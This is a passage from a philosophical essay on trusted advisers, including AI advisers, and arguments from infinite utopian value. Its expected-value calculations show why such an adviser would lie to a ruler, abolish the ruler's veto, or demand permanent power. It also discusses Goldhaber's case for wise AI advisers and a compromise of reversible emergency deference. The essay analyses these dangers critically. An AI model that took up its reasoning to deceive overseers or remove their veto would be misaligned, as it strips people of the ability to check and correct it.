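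### The infinite prize in an adviser's hands

If the trusted adviser accepts the argument about utopia, they will see deceiving the ruler as one more finite cost, and the veto that kept the self-serving adviser honest will be much less effective.

Suppose honest advice gives a utopia worth ω a 1% chance of coming about. A false report of an enemy attack would raise the chance to 3% if the ruler believed it, but reduce it to zero if the ruler saw through the lie and dismissed the adviser. If q is the chance that the ruler sees through the lie, lying is worth (1 − q) × 0.03ω and honesty is worth 0.01ω, so lying is better if q is below two thirds. The ruler can't make up for poor detection with a harsher punishment, because even the adviser's destruction would be a finite loss, which can't outweigh any increase in the chance of utopia.

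Abolishing the ruler's veto may look like another finite cost, but a careful adviser would see that it need not be finite, because a veto can prevent an endless mistake. Suppose the planned society would be permanent, and the adviser has credence p that it would be good, with a value of ω. Otherwise it would be bad, with a value of −ω. Without a veto, founding it is worth

p × ω − (1 − p) × ω.

Now suppose that the ruler can veto the plan and has a probability r of judging it correctly, whether the society would be good or bad. If a veto leaves a world of finite value, the infinite part of the plan's value is

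p × r × ω − (1 − p) × (1 − r) × ω.

Subtracting the second amount from the first gives (p − r)ω. The adviser therefore gains by removing the veto whenever its confidence in the plan is higher than the ruler's reliability.

| Adviser's confidence in the plan | Ruler's reliability | Value of removing the veto |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | −0.1ω |
| 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 70% | +0.2ω |

By this calculation, an adviser who is 60% confident should protect the veto at any finite cost, while one who is 90% confident should remove it at any finite cost. But the adviser's confidence may be misplaced. An adviser who is wrongly certain of a terrible plan has the strongest reason to remove the veto, and is also the one the ruler most needs to stop. Such an adviser might come to see anyone who defends the veto as an enemy of the perfect society.

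Relying on one adviser also replaces many people's moral views with one set of credences. Suppose 5 of the 500 members of a parliament accept the infinite-value argument, and the government proposes to kill a million people for a utopia. The five are outvoted. Now suppose all 500 members follow an adviser who gives the argument 1% credence and ranks acts by expected choiceworthiness. Unless the adviser also gives some credence to an opposing theory with infinite stakes, that 1% is enough for the adviser to recommend the plan, and it passes unanimously. The argument has a 1% share of belief in both cases, but in the second it determines every vote. If other countries use the same adviser, their governments will not object either.

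An adviser might claim to avoid this problem by reporting what the people want. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) examine AI tools that summarize the opinions of large groups. They argue that a people has no single will for such a tool to discover, only reasonable descriptions of what it wants, which people should keep questioning. The summaries should therefore help people choose a direction, as a compass does, and Revel and Pénigaud warn against using them to make binding decisions. They cite Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer interviews one citizen and then decides who will run the country. A summary that played down public disagreement could hide the objections that would have stopped the plan.

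An adviser who wants power can use the infinite-value argument on a ruler by promising a utopia that will come only if the ruler stops interfering. Giving up power is a finite cost, so a ruler who accepts the argument should give it up if that makes the utopia even slightly more likely. This adviser is asking for control of the state, far more than the little money that the stranger in Bostrom's story asked for with a similar promise. An honest adviser who can offer only finite benefits, such as better schools and fewer deaths in childbirth, cannot match the promise of a utopia.

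Hobbes called advice like this exhortation, meaning counsel that an adviser presses passionately, appealing to the listener's emotions instead of reasoning strictly about consequences. He took it as a sign that the adviser was serving his own interests. But passion doesn't reliably distinguish dishonest advisers from sincere ones. A better reason to distrust a request for permanent power is that a ruler who grants it can no longer act if the promise turns out to be false.

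Fisher's reading of the *Statesman* casts doubt on the value of the utopia itself. A utopia in which an adviser met every need would resemble the age of the divine herdsmen, and its citizens would lack the good of governing themselves. Like Berlin's point about conflicting values, this shows that the society would be imperfect, but it defeats the argument only if a life without self-government has no positive value.

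### The case for a wise adviser

Rulers who reject advice can also do great harm. Machiavelli describes the emperor Maximilian I, who told no one his plans. Those around him discovered them only when he began to carry them out, and when they objected he gave way, so he undid one day what he had done the day before. Worse rulers have refused to believe bad news. If Stalin had trusted an adviser who told him in 1932 that starving peasants had no more grain to hide, millions might have lived.

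In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, an essay on a personal blog, Goldhaber argues that AI advisers could help humanity avoid the worst disasters. Goldhaber is mainly concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems at an accelerating pace. In one scenario, everyone has an adviser that uses reliable methods to find out what is true. If the explosion is dangerous, people learn this from their advisers and know that everyone else is learning it too, which makes it easier to act together. In another, rival governments all get good strategic advice, understand that a race could ruin them, and agree on ways to verify that the others have stopped.

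Goldhaber insists that no one should design the advisers to favour a particular policy, because people could then no longer trust them. The essay also lists reasons for doubt: the advisers might flatter their users or share the biases of the companies that built them, it may be too hard to confirm that their advice is wise, and people might gradually lose control to them.

The possible benefit is large enough to justify some risk. Suppose that without the adviser there is a 20% chance that humanity dies out and an 80% chance of an endless good future worth ω. With the adviser, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, but there is a chance t that the adviser creates an endless tyranny worth −ω. Relying on the adviser is then worth

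(0.9 − t) × ω − t × ω,

compared with 0.8ω without it, so the adviser is worth having if t is below 5%. No one can measure t. But the same infinite stakes that make a bad adviser so dangerous also make it dangerous to turn away a good one.

Most of what Goldhaber hopes for does not require obedience. In both scenarios, people hear the advice, know that others are hearing it and decide for themselves. A famine warning can save lives even if the ruler keeps a veto, provided the ruler listens. Emergencies are harder, because a government with ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack may have to follow its adviser unchecked or do without the advice. Hamilton thought that losing a few good laws was a small loss compared with the benefit of stopping bad ones, but the loss is large if the veto blocks the only measure that could have prevented a catastrophe.

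A government could agree in advance to follow its adviser without checking the advice, but only in emergencies and only for measures it could later reverse. The adviser could order an evacuation or close a border, but could not abolish the veto or found a permanent society. People would sometimes die under this compromise, since some disasters may call for an irreversible response. The compromise would also fail if the rulers accepted the infinite-value argument and the adviser said that an endless utopia depended on a single exception, because they would then have to grant the exception.
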